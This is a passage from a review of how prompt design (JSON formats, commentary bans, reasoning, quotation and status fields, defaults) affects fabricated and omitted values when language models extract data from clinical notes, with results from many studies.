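Here *x* is the prompt, *Y* is an answer and *r* is reasoning the model might write first. The formula weights the probability of *Y* given each *r* by the probability that the model writes that *r*.

Reasoning can increase or reduce omissions. In a hypothetical case where it reduces them, suppose that without reasoning the model returns the correct margin, 4, 60% of the time and the default otherwise. With reasoning, it recognises the cut surface as the margin 80% of the time and then returns 4 with a probability of 0.95. When it doesn't recognise the cut surface as the margin, it returns 4 with a probability of 0.50. The overall probability of a correct answer is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86, so omissions fall from 40% to 14%.

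The report doesn't mention chemotherapy. Suppose that without reasoning, the model still answers "Yes" for that field 10% of the time. With reasoning, half of its responses include the fact that some cancer drugs cause fatty liver, and 40% of those responses answer "Yes", compared with 5% of the rest. The overall rate of "Yes" answers is then 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.225, so reasoning more than doubles the rate of fabrication. Letting the model reason can therefore reduce omissions in one field and increase fabricated values in another.

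### The dispute over JSON and reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started much of the debate about strict formats with *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They tested five models, all now old, on reasoning and classification tasks, and compared answers in prose with answers in JSON and two other formats. The JSON had separate fields for the reasoning and the answer. They tried nine variations of the prompt for each task.

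On a puzzle that requires the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in prose and 1.8% in JSON mode, a vendor setting for producing valid JSON. Every JSON-mode response put the answer before the reason, so the written reasoning could only justify the answer afterwards, not help the model reach it.

Parsing errors probably caused another large drop. On school mathematics, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% in prose but 23.4% when the prompt prescribed the JSON fields. Tam and colleagues' error table gives the model a 60% parsing error rate on that task, although they conclude that parsing errors are not the main reason for such losses. When they asked for JSON without prescribing the fields, the model scored 87.0%.

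JSON helped on the one medical task, in which the models chose among 49 diseases from a patient profile. All five models did better when the prompt requested JSON than when they answered in prose. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 41.6% to 60.3%, and to 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format narrows the possible answers. A closed-list field in a registry is similar in form, but this task required the models to infer a likely diagnosis, which an extraction prompt should prevent.

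The structured-output company dottxt published a reply. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objects that the prompts for prose and JSON were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama 3 8B that it "must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt wrote new prompts, with an example of the required structure, and repeated three tasks with the same model:

| Task | Unstructured (%) | Structured (%) |
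|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77 | 78 |
| Last letters of names | 73 | 77 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 41 | 44 |

The criticism of the prompt is fair, and the new results make it unlikely that JSON itself caused the largest losses. The results are weaker evidence that structure improves accuracy, because a company with an interest in the outcome produced them using one small model. The four-point gain on the name puzzle also amounts to just six of 150 questions.

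Both sides left room for reasoning, so neither side's comparison shows what happens when a prompt forbids explanation altogether. Kurt's JSON for the name puzzle, for example, has a reasoning field of up to 250 characters before the answer.

### Losses that begin with the request

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% in free prose to 56.4% when the prompt requested JSON and 54.3% when the decoder also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request.

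These scores include correct answers in broken JSON, which a mask can block, so the small further loss does not contradict the masking theorem.

The requested JSON again had a reasoning field, so the models could explain themselves, but they still lost accuracy. They may have explained less than they did in prose. Across all formats, 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the prose answers to the same questions, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most, in either direction. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a reasoning field in the JSON does not always preserve the reasoning a model would have written in prose.

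When the prompt requested one of the four formats tested, average accuracy rose for three of the newer closed models, by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points each for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. A hospital that runs a small open model on its own machines therefore has more reason to worry about the format than one that uses a recent commercial model.

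Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating the reasoning from the formatting. In one version, the model answered in prose and then converted its answer to the required format in a second pass. This significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened two. In the other, the model reasoned in a hidden passage before writing the formatted answer, which improved 43 combinations and worsened 11.

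These tasks need several steps of mathematical, scientific or logical reasoning, whereas copying a tumour size from a report needs almost none. Lee and colleagues expect that simpler extraction tasks may show smaller effects. Their results are more relevant to a field such as the number of medicines started in hospital, which requires a model to compare two lists. The results do not measure how often a model invents values for missing information, because every question has an answer.

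### Step-by-step reasoning on clinical text

Asking models for reasoning usually made their results on clinical text worse. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using health records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks included extraction, diagnosis, medical coding, summarising and question answering. It ran each model once with a prompt asking for only the final answer and once with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning first.

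The answer-only prompts are very close to rule 4. One includes the instruction "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION", and another forbids "any additional commentary". This makes the study the largest clinical comparison of a commentary ban with required reasoning. Of the 95 models, 82 scored higher with the ban. GPT-4o's average score fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100 when it had to reason, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 44.2 to 42.1. Weaker models tended to lose a larger share of their scores. The few models that improved with reasoning gained at most 2.2 points. Answer-only prompts also did better when the team tried four more pairs of prompts on four models.

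GPT-4o's two scores differed more on cases where it wrote more reasoning. The team compared both prompts on the same cases, so the difficulty of those cases cannot fully explain this. The losses were smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the source text. Numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations were more common in the reasoning behind wrong answers, which is a concern for registries that collect tumour sizes and blood results.

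However, the averages combine extraction with other tasks, such as diagnosis and summarising, so they don't show how much reasoning harmed extraction. Some of the loss may also come from unusable outputs. For one analysis, the team kept only models that gave a valid response to more than 90% of the reasoning prompts, which implies that others fell short. Models trained to reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, may also still produce hidden reasoning when a prompt asks only for the answer.

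The study also looked for hallucinations and omissions, but only in the reasoning itself. Another model, OpenAI's o3, judged the reasoning of four models on two diagnosis tasks and one that predicts whether a patient will die:

| Model | Reasoning with a hallucination (%) | Reasoning with an omission (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.4 | 3.0 |
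| Me-LLaMA-70B | 27.5 | 87.8 |

A clinical expert reviewed a sample of 200 and agreed with about 97% of the hallucinations and 98% of the omissions that the judge flagged. This shows that the judge raised few false alarms, but not how many errors it missed.

Here a hallucination is any claim in the reasoning that is medically false or unsupported by the input, and an omission is an important fact missing from the reasoning. Both differ from a fabricated value or a wrongly used default in a database field. The answer-only outputs contained no reasoning to judge, so the figures cannot show whether the ban reduced either error. They do show that reasoning can introduce unsupported claims, which might then be entered in a field.

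Reasoning written for a particular field may work better than a general request to think step by step. *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) uses a prompt with worked examples that identify the patient's main complaint, find its onset, and then verify the answer. OPQRST is a checklist that clinicians use to ask about symptoms, beginning with their onset. Adding the verification step raised F1 for onset from 0.86 to 0.94. The step was intended to reduce hallucinations, but F1 reflects both false and missed entries, so the gain doesn't show that fabrication fell.

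### Places to keep the explanation

A developer can forbid text around the JSON and still give the model somewhere to record evidence or doubt. The table shows what a model might return for the liver report if it guesses that the patient had chemotherapy. The correct value is "Not specified".

| Prompt design | Possible output for "Chemotherapy before surgery" |
|---|---|
| total ban | `"Yes"` |
| reasoning before the JSON | The report doesn't mention chemotherapy, but steatosis can follow it. `"Yes"` |
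| quotation field | `{"quote": "moderate steatosis", "value": "Yes"}` |
| reason field | `{"reason": "fatty liver suggests earlier treatment", "value": "Yes"}` |
| status field | `{"status": "inferred", "value": "Yes"}` |
| second formatting pass | First pass: Chemotherapy is possible, given the steatosis. Second pass: `"Yes"` |

All six outputs contain the same fabricated value. The model leaves some sign that it guessed in every case except under the total ban on commentary, but the second pass also loses that sign unless the hospital keeps the prose.

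A model can reason before writing the JSON without any change to the schema, as in Spaanderman and colleagues' six-rule prompt. Nguyen and colleagues add a mask that takes effect only after the reasoning. If an opening curly bracket triggers the mask, a bracket within the reasoning can cut the reasoning short, so they also tested a version that applies the mask only when the model tries to end its response.

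With this version, Llama 3 8B solved 77.9% of school mathematics problems, compared with 66.2% in ordinary prose. Part of the gain may come from easier scoring, since a prose answer counted only if it came after a set phrase. The paper also gives 48.9% for ordinary constrained decoding, but Tam and colleagues report the same figure and margin for JSON that was only requested in the prompt, so it doesn't seem to be a fair comparison with that method. None of these figures concerns extraction, so any benefit for clinical fields is only plausible.

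### Quotations beside each value

A quotation is the easiest form of explanation for software to check. It should come before the value in the schema, so that the model has to look for evidence before it gives a value. GPT-3.5's answers to the name puzzle show what can happen when the value comes first.

The closest clinical test comes from *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction* (Gero, Singh and colleagues, 2023), which used a series of separate requests to the same model. The model extracted a list of items, looked for any it had missed, looked for a passage to support each one, and removed those that the evidence didn't support. In the paper's illustration, a model lists liver fibrosis as a diagnosis, but the passage it finds says that doctors had ruled fibrosis out, so the final step deletes it.

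They measured the effect on medication names in 105 short extracts from clinical notes, using GPT-3.5:

| Steps used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| extraction only | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| with a search for missing items | 0.881 | 0.946 |
| with removal based on evidence | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| all steps | 0.942 | 0.928 |

Removing unsupported items cut the share of wrong entries from 7.1% to 5.1% but raised the share of missed drugs from 7.2% to 8.4%. With all the steps, precision still improved and recall returned to its original level. This measured benefit in clinical extraction is small, and it is only indirect evidence about fabrication, because the scoring required an exact match and a real drug under a different name also counted as wrong.

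Gero and colleagues also combined all the steps into one long prompt, which did slightly worse than plain extraction. Adding a quotation field to a single strict prompt may therefore not help as much as checking the evidence in a separate request. A newer model might be able to extract the data and check the evidence in one request, but this would need testing.

*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study outside medicine, had two models extract 76 fields from Chinese engineering records, with and without a verbatim quotation for each value. Without quotations, recall was between 0.97 and 1.00. Checking the quotations turned some errors into missing values, but recall fell to about 0.9. The check could not find values that a model had overlooked, so Wu and colleagues also compared the two models' answers. In a clinical schema,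 a quotation check would likewise miss a wrong "Not specified", because the model has nothing to quote when it returns the default.

Some of the lost values may have been correct but had imperfect quotations. The team later accepted quotations that skipped words, as long as every fragment appeared in the records in the right order. If the quotation for an important field still failed, the team ran the model once more on only the relevant part of the text. Huang and colleagues plan to replace a value with null when its quotation fails, but a hospital could try both repairs first.

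Models also invent or alter quotations. In *VERDICT* (2026), a study of data extraction from chemistry articles, only 325 of 653 evidence snippets were well supported by the article's text, and 115 had no verbatim overlap with it. Numbers were much more reliable, since 231 of 235 appeared in the article. But 15 of those were in the wrong field, which a search for the number would miss. In the liver report, a search for "4 mm" would likewise seem to confirm a tumour size of 4.

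Even an exact quotation may not support the extracted value. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this by having models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines. A program checked whether each quotation was in the source, and a language model judged whether it fully supported the claim. The best systems, including GPT-5.4, met the standard for around 75% of claims. The models answered questions rather than filling fields, but "moderate steatosis", quoted as evidence of chemotherapy, would also pass the first check and fail the second.

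### Reasons, status and a second pass

A reason field can record doubts that a quotation cannot, such as whether "cut surface" means the surgical margin. But software can't easily check a free-text reason, and a reviewer may accept a bad guess because the reason sounds plausible. The reason also may not describe how the model arrived at the value. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* cites earlier work showing that written reasoning can be convincing but have little connection to the actual basis of the answer.

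A status field with the options "stated", "inferred" and "not documented" is easier to use, because a registry could automatically send every "inferred" value to a person or replace it with the default. It could also catch contradictions, such as a "Yes" whose status is "not documented". None of the studies discussed here measures whether models label their guesses correctly, or whether having to choose a label makes them guess less. Both are plausible, but a model that invents a value could also mark it "stated". Adding a quotation would at least give a reviewer something to compare with the note.

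Good evidence supports using a second pass for formatting in reasoning tasks, but extraction adds a risk. If the first pass produces "chemotherapy is possible", the second has to turn that into "Yes", "No" or "Not specified", and the doubt is lost unless the schema has a field for it. The second pass can also introduce mistakes, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B. It needs another request for every note and, by Lee and colleagues' estimate, roughly twice as many tokens.

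For most registries, a sensible compromise is to forbid text outside the JSON but add a quotation and a status to the fields where a guess would do the most harm. Adding them to every field would make the output much longer to review. Chemotherapy is a good candidate because the liver report contains a clue that could lead the model to guess. A quotation is less useful for tumour size, since a reviewer can quickly find the number in such a short report.

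## What clinical extraction studies found

Most of the experiments described so far vary one part of a prompt, often on nonmedical text. Clinical studies usually run a finished prompt on medical records and count how often the output matches what a person extracted. Their scores help show whether strict prompts work at all, but seldom separate invented values from missed ones.

### Strict prompts on pathology and radiology reports

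Spaanderman and colleagues ran 630 experiments on 4,060 reports, combining 15 models, six prompting strategies and seven datasets (the soft-tissue tumour reports came in an English and a Dutch set). Every prompt included the default rule and a ban on commentary around the JSON. The table shows the score of the best combination of model and prompting strategy for each dataset, along with the agreement between human raters where more than one had read the reports.

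| Reports | Number | Best score | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal liver metastases | 864 | 0.89 | one rater only |
| Liver tumours | 289 | 0.95 | one rater only |
| Neurodegenerative diseases | 948 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Soft-tissue tumours, English | 300 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Soft-tissue tumours, Dutch | 327 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Melanomas | 1,252 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Sarcomas | 80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

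These scores are close to human agreement, but the 0.81 for melanomas does not mean that the model did better than a rater. The model's score measures agreement with the raters' final agreed answers, while the raters' score measures agreement with each other. If two raters each get 90% of fields right but make their mistakes on different fields, they match each other on only 80%. The best scores are also slightly inflated, because the team chose the best of 90 combinations using the same reports that it used for scoring.

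Models with 4 to 40 billion parameters did about as well as those with more than 150 billion, averaging 0.77 and 0.78 with their best prompts. Only models under 4 billion did much worse, averaging 0.57. Models specialised for medicine averaged 0.73, so they had no advantage over general ones.

The "prompt graph" strategy, which splits the form into smaller questions and uses the answers to choose the next question, performed best most often. It led in 37 of the 105 pairings of model and dataset, where it improved on a prompt without examples by 12.7% on average. Prompts with three worked examples performed best in 28 pairings, with an average gain of 5.1%.

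None of these comparisons tests a prompt with one of the rules removed. For fields with a closed list of answers, Spaanderman and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for each permitted answer and average the results, which stops a very common "Not specified" from dominating the score. However, an invented tumour grade and a wrongly used default both lower that average. The study therefore shows that prompts with these rules can work well on real reports, but not whether the rules are the reason or which kind of error remains.

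### Fields with nothing to extract

A German study of prostate cancer comes closer to separating the errors. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to fill a research database from the notes of 100 patients. A case report form is the fixed list of questions that researchers answer for every patient in a clinical study, and this one had 61 fields. The prompt gave a default for every field, five worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The model processed each note five times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

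The team developed the prompt on 90 patients and tested it on the other ten. About 84% of fields matched in both groups. The abstract adds that the model disagreed with a specific value in 8.1% and 8.6% of cases, but that is only about half of the mismatches. The full results show the rest:

| Database | Model | Development (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a value | the same value | 75.2 | 79.0 |
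| a value | a different value | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| a value | the default | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| the default | the default | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| the default | a value | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| blank | a value | 4.7 | 2.5 |

In the development group, the model supplied a value for 6.8% of fields where the database had none. Many of these were real values that hospital staff had missed when filling in the database during routine work, not fabrications. Nachbar and colleagues checked 24 patients for whom staff had not entered the date of a score for how well the patient manages daily life. The note contained the date in 23 cases.

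The paper reports that the model found all 23 dates, but its table shows that only 14 were right and eight were wrong. The other was 1 January 1901, which the study treats elsewhere as a default, so the model had missed the date and the scoring software had counted the default as an answer. In the 24th case, the note contained no date and the model invented one. A simple comparison with the database would have counted all 24 as fabricated.

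The test group gives a better estimate because a medical physicist checked its reference values against the notes and corrected about 7.5% of the routine entries. Even with the corrected reference, the model supplied a value for 5.5% of fields that had none, and it omitted values in 2.0%. Nachbar and colleagues call the added values hallucinations and trace most of them to confusion between tumour staging from clinical examination and staging from surgical tissue.

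The risk for a field that the source text doesn't mention is much higher than 5.5%, because few of the compared fields were of this kind. The checked database held a default in 7.8% of all comparisons. The model returned the default in 4.8% and a value in 3.0%, so it failed to use the default in 38% of these cases, despite an explicit instruction. That rate is very uncertain because the test included only ten patients. The larger Llama 3.1 70B filled in more of the blank fields, and its match rate on the test group fell to 80%.

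Most case report forms have far more empty fields than this. Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini (2025) examined 200 completed forms from an Italian hospital for *Converting Annotated Clinical Cases into Structured Case Report Forms* and found about 90% of the items unfilled. On such a form, even a low fabrication rate produces many false entries.

Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms*, measured this on 290 notes from an emergency department in Turin. Their form has 134 items, and "unknown" is a permitted answer for every one. They asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters about each item separately, so the model never had to write a long JSON object. The results, as shares of all answers, were:

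| The note | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| is silent on the item | 90.42 | 5.96 |
| gives the information | 1.57 | 2.05 |

That means an average note contains answers for five items and no information on the other 129. The model invented values for about eight of the 129 and got about two of the five right, so a database built this way would contain nearly four fabricated values for every correct one. This problem is not visible in the overall accuracy of 92.0%, which is lower than the 96.3% that a program would score by always answering "unknown".

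The small model tested by Kaczmarek and colleagues answered "unknown" too rarely, even though every question allowed it as an escape value. "Unknown" was correct for 96.4% of the items, but the model can't have given it for more than 92.5%, even if every error on an informative item was an omission. Their abstract says the opposite, that the model is biased towards cautious "unknown" answers. Most of the small models in Usman's tests also used the escape value too rarely.

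### How four other studies handled missing information

Studies of four other diseases report high accuracy, but each treats missing information differently.

- Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, extracted 185 fields from ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere.
- Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, asked ten yes-or-no questions about patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that often scar the lungs.
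- Meretukov, Grechukhina and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records*, extracted eight variables from Russian breast cancer records.
- Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, extracted 18 fields from German outpatient reports on multiple sclerosis.

| Disease | Models | Notes checked | Reference | Rule for missing information | Separate counts of fabrication and omission |
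|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endometriosis | three local models, 7 to 20 billion parameters | 49 reports | answers verified by experts | no prompt rule stated; scored as "NOT_MENTION" | none |
| Interstitial lung disease | 12 models | 100 notes | consensus of three specialists | "No" in the printed prompts | none, but precision and recall |
| Breast cancer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | records of 366 patients | five oncologists; a senior one rechecked a tenth | leave blank | none; two blanks count as a match |
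| Multiple sclerosis | commercial models, alone and as a group of three | 30 reports | agreed by two specialists and two junior doctors | none stated | none |

In the breast cancer study, counting shared blanks as agreement greatly raised the scores. Meretukov and colleagues report 94.8% agreement between the model and the oncologist on the date when a cancer returned locally, which corresponds to 347 of the 366 patients. Both had left the date blank for 346 of them, so their dates matched for only one of the 20 patients for whom either gave a date. For cancer that had spread further, the reported agreement was 88.8%, but the dates matched for only 11 of the 52 patients for whom either gave a date.

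Counting the shared blanks as correct was right, but they show only that the model can leave a field empty. In 16 of the 20 local cases, only one side had a date, and the paper doesn't report how many were possible fabrications and how many were omissions. The model was much better at tumour markers, with agreement between 85% and 93% where both sides gave a value.

Blank fields also determined which patients entered the final analysis. Meretukov and colleagues began with 7,756 patients and kept the 2,347 for whom the model had filled in all five tumour markers. They attribute the gaps to doctors not recording the markers, which is probably true of most. But a patient would also have been excluded if the model had missed a recorded marker, and the dataset does not distinguish between these two causes.

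In the lung disease study, both prompts that Chen and colleagues print require the answer "No" when the note contains nothing relevant, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how many "No" answers came from that default.

The errors on "Yes" are easier to interpret, and they differed sharply between models that had received identical prompts:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.955 | 0.970 |
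| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.959 | 0.796 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.535 | 0.938 |

Nearly half of the "Yes" answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo were wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "Yes" answers were rarely wrong, but it missed a fifth of the cases where "Yes" was correct. A prompt tuned to stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from inventing findings could therefore make Claude miss more of them. The best model's overall accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 96.2% for the three specialists. Chen and colleagues scored each specialist's answers against the consensus the three later reached.

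One of these prompts also requires an inference. The model must report whether the patient has interstitial lung disease "as explicitly stated in the note", but must also answer "Yes" if the patient takes nintedanib or pirfenidone. A diagnosis inferred from a prescription would normally count as unsupported, but here it counts as correct because the specialists worked from the same prompts. Precision depends on which answers the reference accepts, so this study's precision can't be compared with that of a study that accepts only stated diagnoses.

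In the study by Poser and colleagues, the models often confused cases where the report didn't mention a walking aid with cases where the patient didn't need one. The team told the models to interpret walking aids in light of the other examination findings, which encourages inference. Even when the team accepted only answers that at least two of three models agreed on, the walking aid was wrong in six of the 30 reports.

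The same combined output had 36 errors in 537 answers, or 6.7%. On review, the team accepted 28 of these as reasonable readings of the report, which lowered the error rate to 1.5%, compared with about 2% for neurologists. The team had refined the prompt over nine rounds on these same 30 reports, so it will probably produce more errors on new ones.

Models compared least favourably with people in the endometriosis study, where the best model, gpt-oss-20b, got 86.0% of fields right and a research assistant got 98.4%. Li and colleagues say that the model's errors on text and closed-list fields were often omissions or wrong terms, but they don't give counts. The model scored 97.3% on dates and 77.3% on closed lists. Closed lists made up 157 of the 185 fields, so it is hard to see how the overall figure could be as high as 86.0%.

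Precision and recall cannot replace separate counts of invented and missed values. If a report gives a tumour size of 23 mm and the model returns 4, the error usually lowers both measures, even though the model has neither filled in a field the report doesn't mention nor returned a default. The discussion in *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, a study of breast pathology reports, treats low precision as a sign of possible fabrication and low recall as a sign of missed values, which is reasonable as a first guess.

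### Moving the defaults into code

If models use defaults unreliably, one option is to stop asking for them. Zabolotnii (2026), in *LLM StructCore*, tried this on the same type of 134-item form, with notes from the same Turin hospital. The work takes place in two stages:

1. A language model summarises the note under nine headings, such as vital signs, symptoms and medications. The prompt tells it to include only facts that the note states, and not to infer or guess.
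2. An ordinary program, with no language model, reads lines such as "Heart Rate: 105 bpm" from the summary. It matches each to an item on the form, converts it to a permitted value (here "tachycardic", meaning a fast heartbeat) and writes "unknown" for every item it hasn't filled.

The model therefore doesn't have to write out the hundred-plus default values. The short summary is also easier to format. In preliminary tests, a compressed model with 4 billion parameters failed to produce valid JSON more than 30% of the time when it had to fill all 134 fields. When it had to fill only nine headings, it produced valid JSON for all ten notes in a small trial.

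Valid output was again often inaccurate. On 80 English notes, the best configuration produced 236 correct values, 170 false positives and 128 false negatives, so about 42% of the values it supplied were wrong. Its F1 on a hidden test set was 0.63, compared with 0.68 for the best team in the competition.

The program also contains "gates" that delete doubtful values. One gate deletes a record of active cancer unless the summary contains both a cancer term and a sign of current disease, such as chemotherapy. A family history of cancer is not enough. For the four items with the most detailed results, the gates cut false positives from 46 to 14. Zabolotnii says the gates lost no true values but gives no counts for those. The reported average is 3.2 false positives removed per note, but a fall of 32 over 80 notes is 0.4 per note.

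Code can also introduce unsupported inferences. One of Zabolotnii's rules can record cardiovascular disease based on the patient's medication, and this item produced 13 false positives in the Italian notes. Such a rule is easy to find and delete because every value can be traced to a line of the summary and a line of code. However, the code can't recover a fact that the summary left out.

The study doesn't report how many values the same model would have fabricated with a single prompt for all 134 items, so the design's effect on fabrication is unmeasured. The design is promising for small models that can't reliably follow a long schema.

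### Training the model instead

In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, Abumelha, AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model itself, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task. The clinical notes came from a US licensing examination in which medical students write up staged consultations. For each of ten cases, the examiners list the features a good note should contain, and the model must find the matching text or return nothing.

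In the first phase of training, the model (Mistral Nemo) learned from notes paired with expert annotators' answers. In the second, it extracted features by itself, and software compared them with the experts' features. An extracted feature with no good match counted as a hallucination, and an expert's feature with no good match counted as missing. When the model had been confident in a wrong answer, the training added a penalty, with a weight of 0.2 for hallucinations and 0.5 for missing features. The team gave missing features the heavier weight because the model was still missing more features than it invented.

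The results on a test set with 20,360 features were:

| Version | Hallucinated features | Missing features |
|---|---|---|
| prompt with examples, no training | 3,081 (15.1%) | 6,376 (31.3%) |
| ordinary fine-tuning on 100 notes | 465 (2.3%) | 957 (4.7%) |
| both phases, 700 notes | 311 (1.5%) | 708 (3.5%) |

Invented and missed information both fell by about 90%, which is good evidence that a model can reduce one without increasing the other. Ordinary fine-tuning on only 100 notes accounted for about 95% of each reduction. The penalties helped a little. When Abumelha and colleagues trained versions with and without penalties on 100 notes, the version with penalties was right on 124 features that the other got wrong, and wrong on 88 that the other got right.

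These hallucinations were probably real phrases matched to the wrong feature, not fabricated values, because software in every version discarded any extracted text that it couldn't find in the note. Much of the padding in Barali and Paudel's lists was of the same kind. The test notes described the same ten cases as the training notes, so a hospital with thousands of different patients probably wouldn't see as large an improvement. It would also need experts to label its own notes first.

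### The search for a controlled clinical test

No published study appears to have compared extraction from the same hospital notes with and without the default rule while counting fabricated values and omissions separately, although a few come close.

*MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Karim and Uzuner, 2026) is the nearest study in design, and it varies the schema. It uses 199 synthetic transcripts of nursing observations, labelled by expert nurses. The full schema has 193 possible observations. For the pruned version, software selected the observations most likely to be relevant to each transcript and showed the model only those. Karim and Uzuner tested both versions with and without similar worked examples retrieved from the training data.

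| Model | Retrieved examples | Full schema: precision / recall (%) | Pruned schema: precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | no | 72.9 / 52.8 | 74.6 / 64.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | yes | 77.2 / 68.2 | 78.6 / 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | no | 82.0 / 73.2 | 69.8 / 83.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | yes | 78.6 / 82.0 | 81.7 / 73.5 |

When no examples were given, the shorter schema helped Llama find more true observations without lowering its precision. With GPT-5.2, the share of reported observations that were wrong rose from 18% to 30%, while the share of true observations it missed fell from 27% to 16%. Karim and Uzuner suggest that a short list works like a checklist and encourages the model to tick items on weak evidence. That fits the result without examples, but it can't explain why the shorter schema raised GPT-5.2's precision and lowered its recall when examples were given.

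The comparison also does not isolate the effect of removing fields, because the pruned version shortened some lists of permitted values too. Every prompt told the model to leave out unsupported observations and not to include explanations, so the experiment did not test the effect of either instruction.

Karim and Uzuner break down the errors made by their best configuration. Of 608 false positives, 498 were observations that weren't in the reference, and the other 110 were wrong values. Of 485 false negatives, 382 were missed observations. But 159 of the false positives and 147 of the false negatives occurred only because an identifier was written as "03" in the reference and "3" in the system's output, so more than a quarter of the apparent errors were unrelated to how well the model had read the transcript.

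*Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* tested prompt wording on 100 real emergency department reports by adding elements to a basic prompt one at a time. "Negation or constraint", medical context and explanation brought the largest gains. Giving the model a role or naming the type of report helped less. The result is encouraging for the default rule, which resembles rules about negation and constraints. But the study treats negation and constraints as one category, so the gain can't be credited to a default. Because each element was added to those already in the prompt, its measured effect may also depend on the order.

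*Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale* reports that models answered inconsistently when asked whether a patient had a history of a condition that the note didn't mention. Sometimes they answered "no", and sometimes they said that the note didn't settle the question. The ambiguity went away when the researchers instead asked whether a history of the condition could be found in the note, because "no" is then correct whenever the note doesn't mention one. Developers could easily try this change, although the researchers describe it as something they noticed rather than as a controlled comparison.

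Other studies adopt sensible rules without testing their effects. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* required Microsoft Copilot to return "Not documented" if a score was absent or ambiguous, and to support every extracted value with a snippet from the note. The team used the same prompt for every patient, so the accuracy it measured reflects the whole setup and can't be attributed to either rule.

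Murin compared prompts on real discharge summaries but had no labelled answers to show which prompt produced the right answers. The commentary ban has had the largest clinical test, on 95 models, but the alternative prompt required step-by-step reasoning rather than just allowing an explanation. No clinical study has yet shown the effect of deleting only rule 4.

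## Testing a prompt on your own notes

A hospital can measure the effect of each rule on its own records, and the results will tell it more about its own reports than figures from business documents or social media posts. The work has five steps:

1. Label a sample of notes. For each field, record the correct value or mark the note as silent.
2. Score the silent notes separately from the informative ones, meaning those that do give the information.
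3. Run every prompt on the same notes and compare the outputs note by note.
4. Read the errors and sort them by cause.
5. Repeat the test when the model or the schema changes.

Labelling takes the most time, but one set of labels serves for every prompt.

### Labelling the notes

For each important field, the sample needs some notes that give the information and some that don't. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* instructed models to return an empty list for patients with no current medication, but all 200 patients had at least one, so the test could not show whether the models would follow that instruction.

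People should label the notes before they see any output, because a plausible guess from the model might sway them. Nachbar and colleagues found errors in routine database entries, so an existing database is a poor substitute for these labels. Huang and colleagues plan to have two clinically trained annotators independently review the records of at least 200 patients. For 50 of those patients, a third reviewer will settle the disputed values without seeing the annotators' answers or the model's.

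Models are bad at finding omissions, so a second model is a weak check for missed information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models by giving them a consultation transcript and having them separately score two versions of the clinical note, one of them flawed. Their ability to score the flawed version lower was 0.79 to 0.94 when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing, where 0.5 is chance. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A schema already provides a list of what to look for, so a checker should go through it field by field instead of asking whether anything is missing. The study tested two methods that listed facts first, and the better one still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, so this kind of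 check can't replace human labels.

### Present, null and missing

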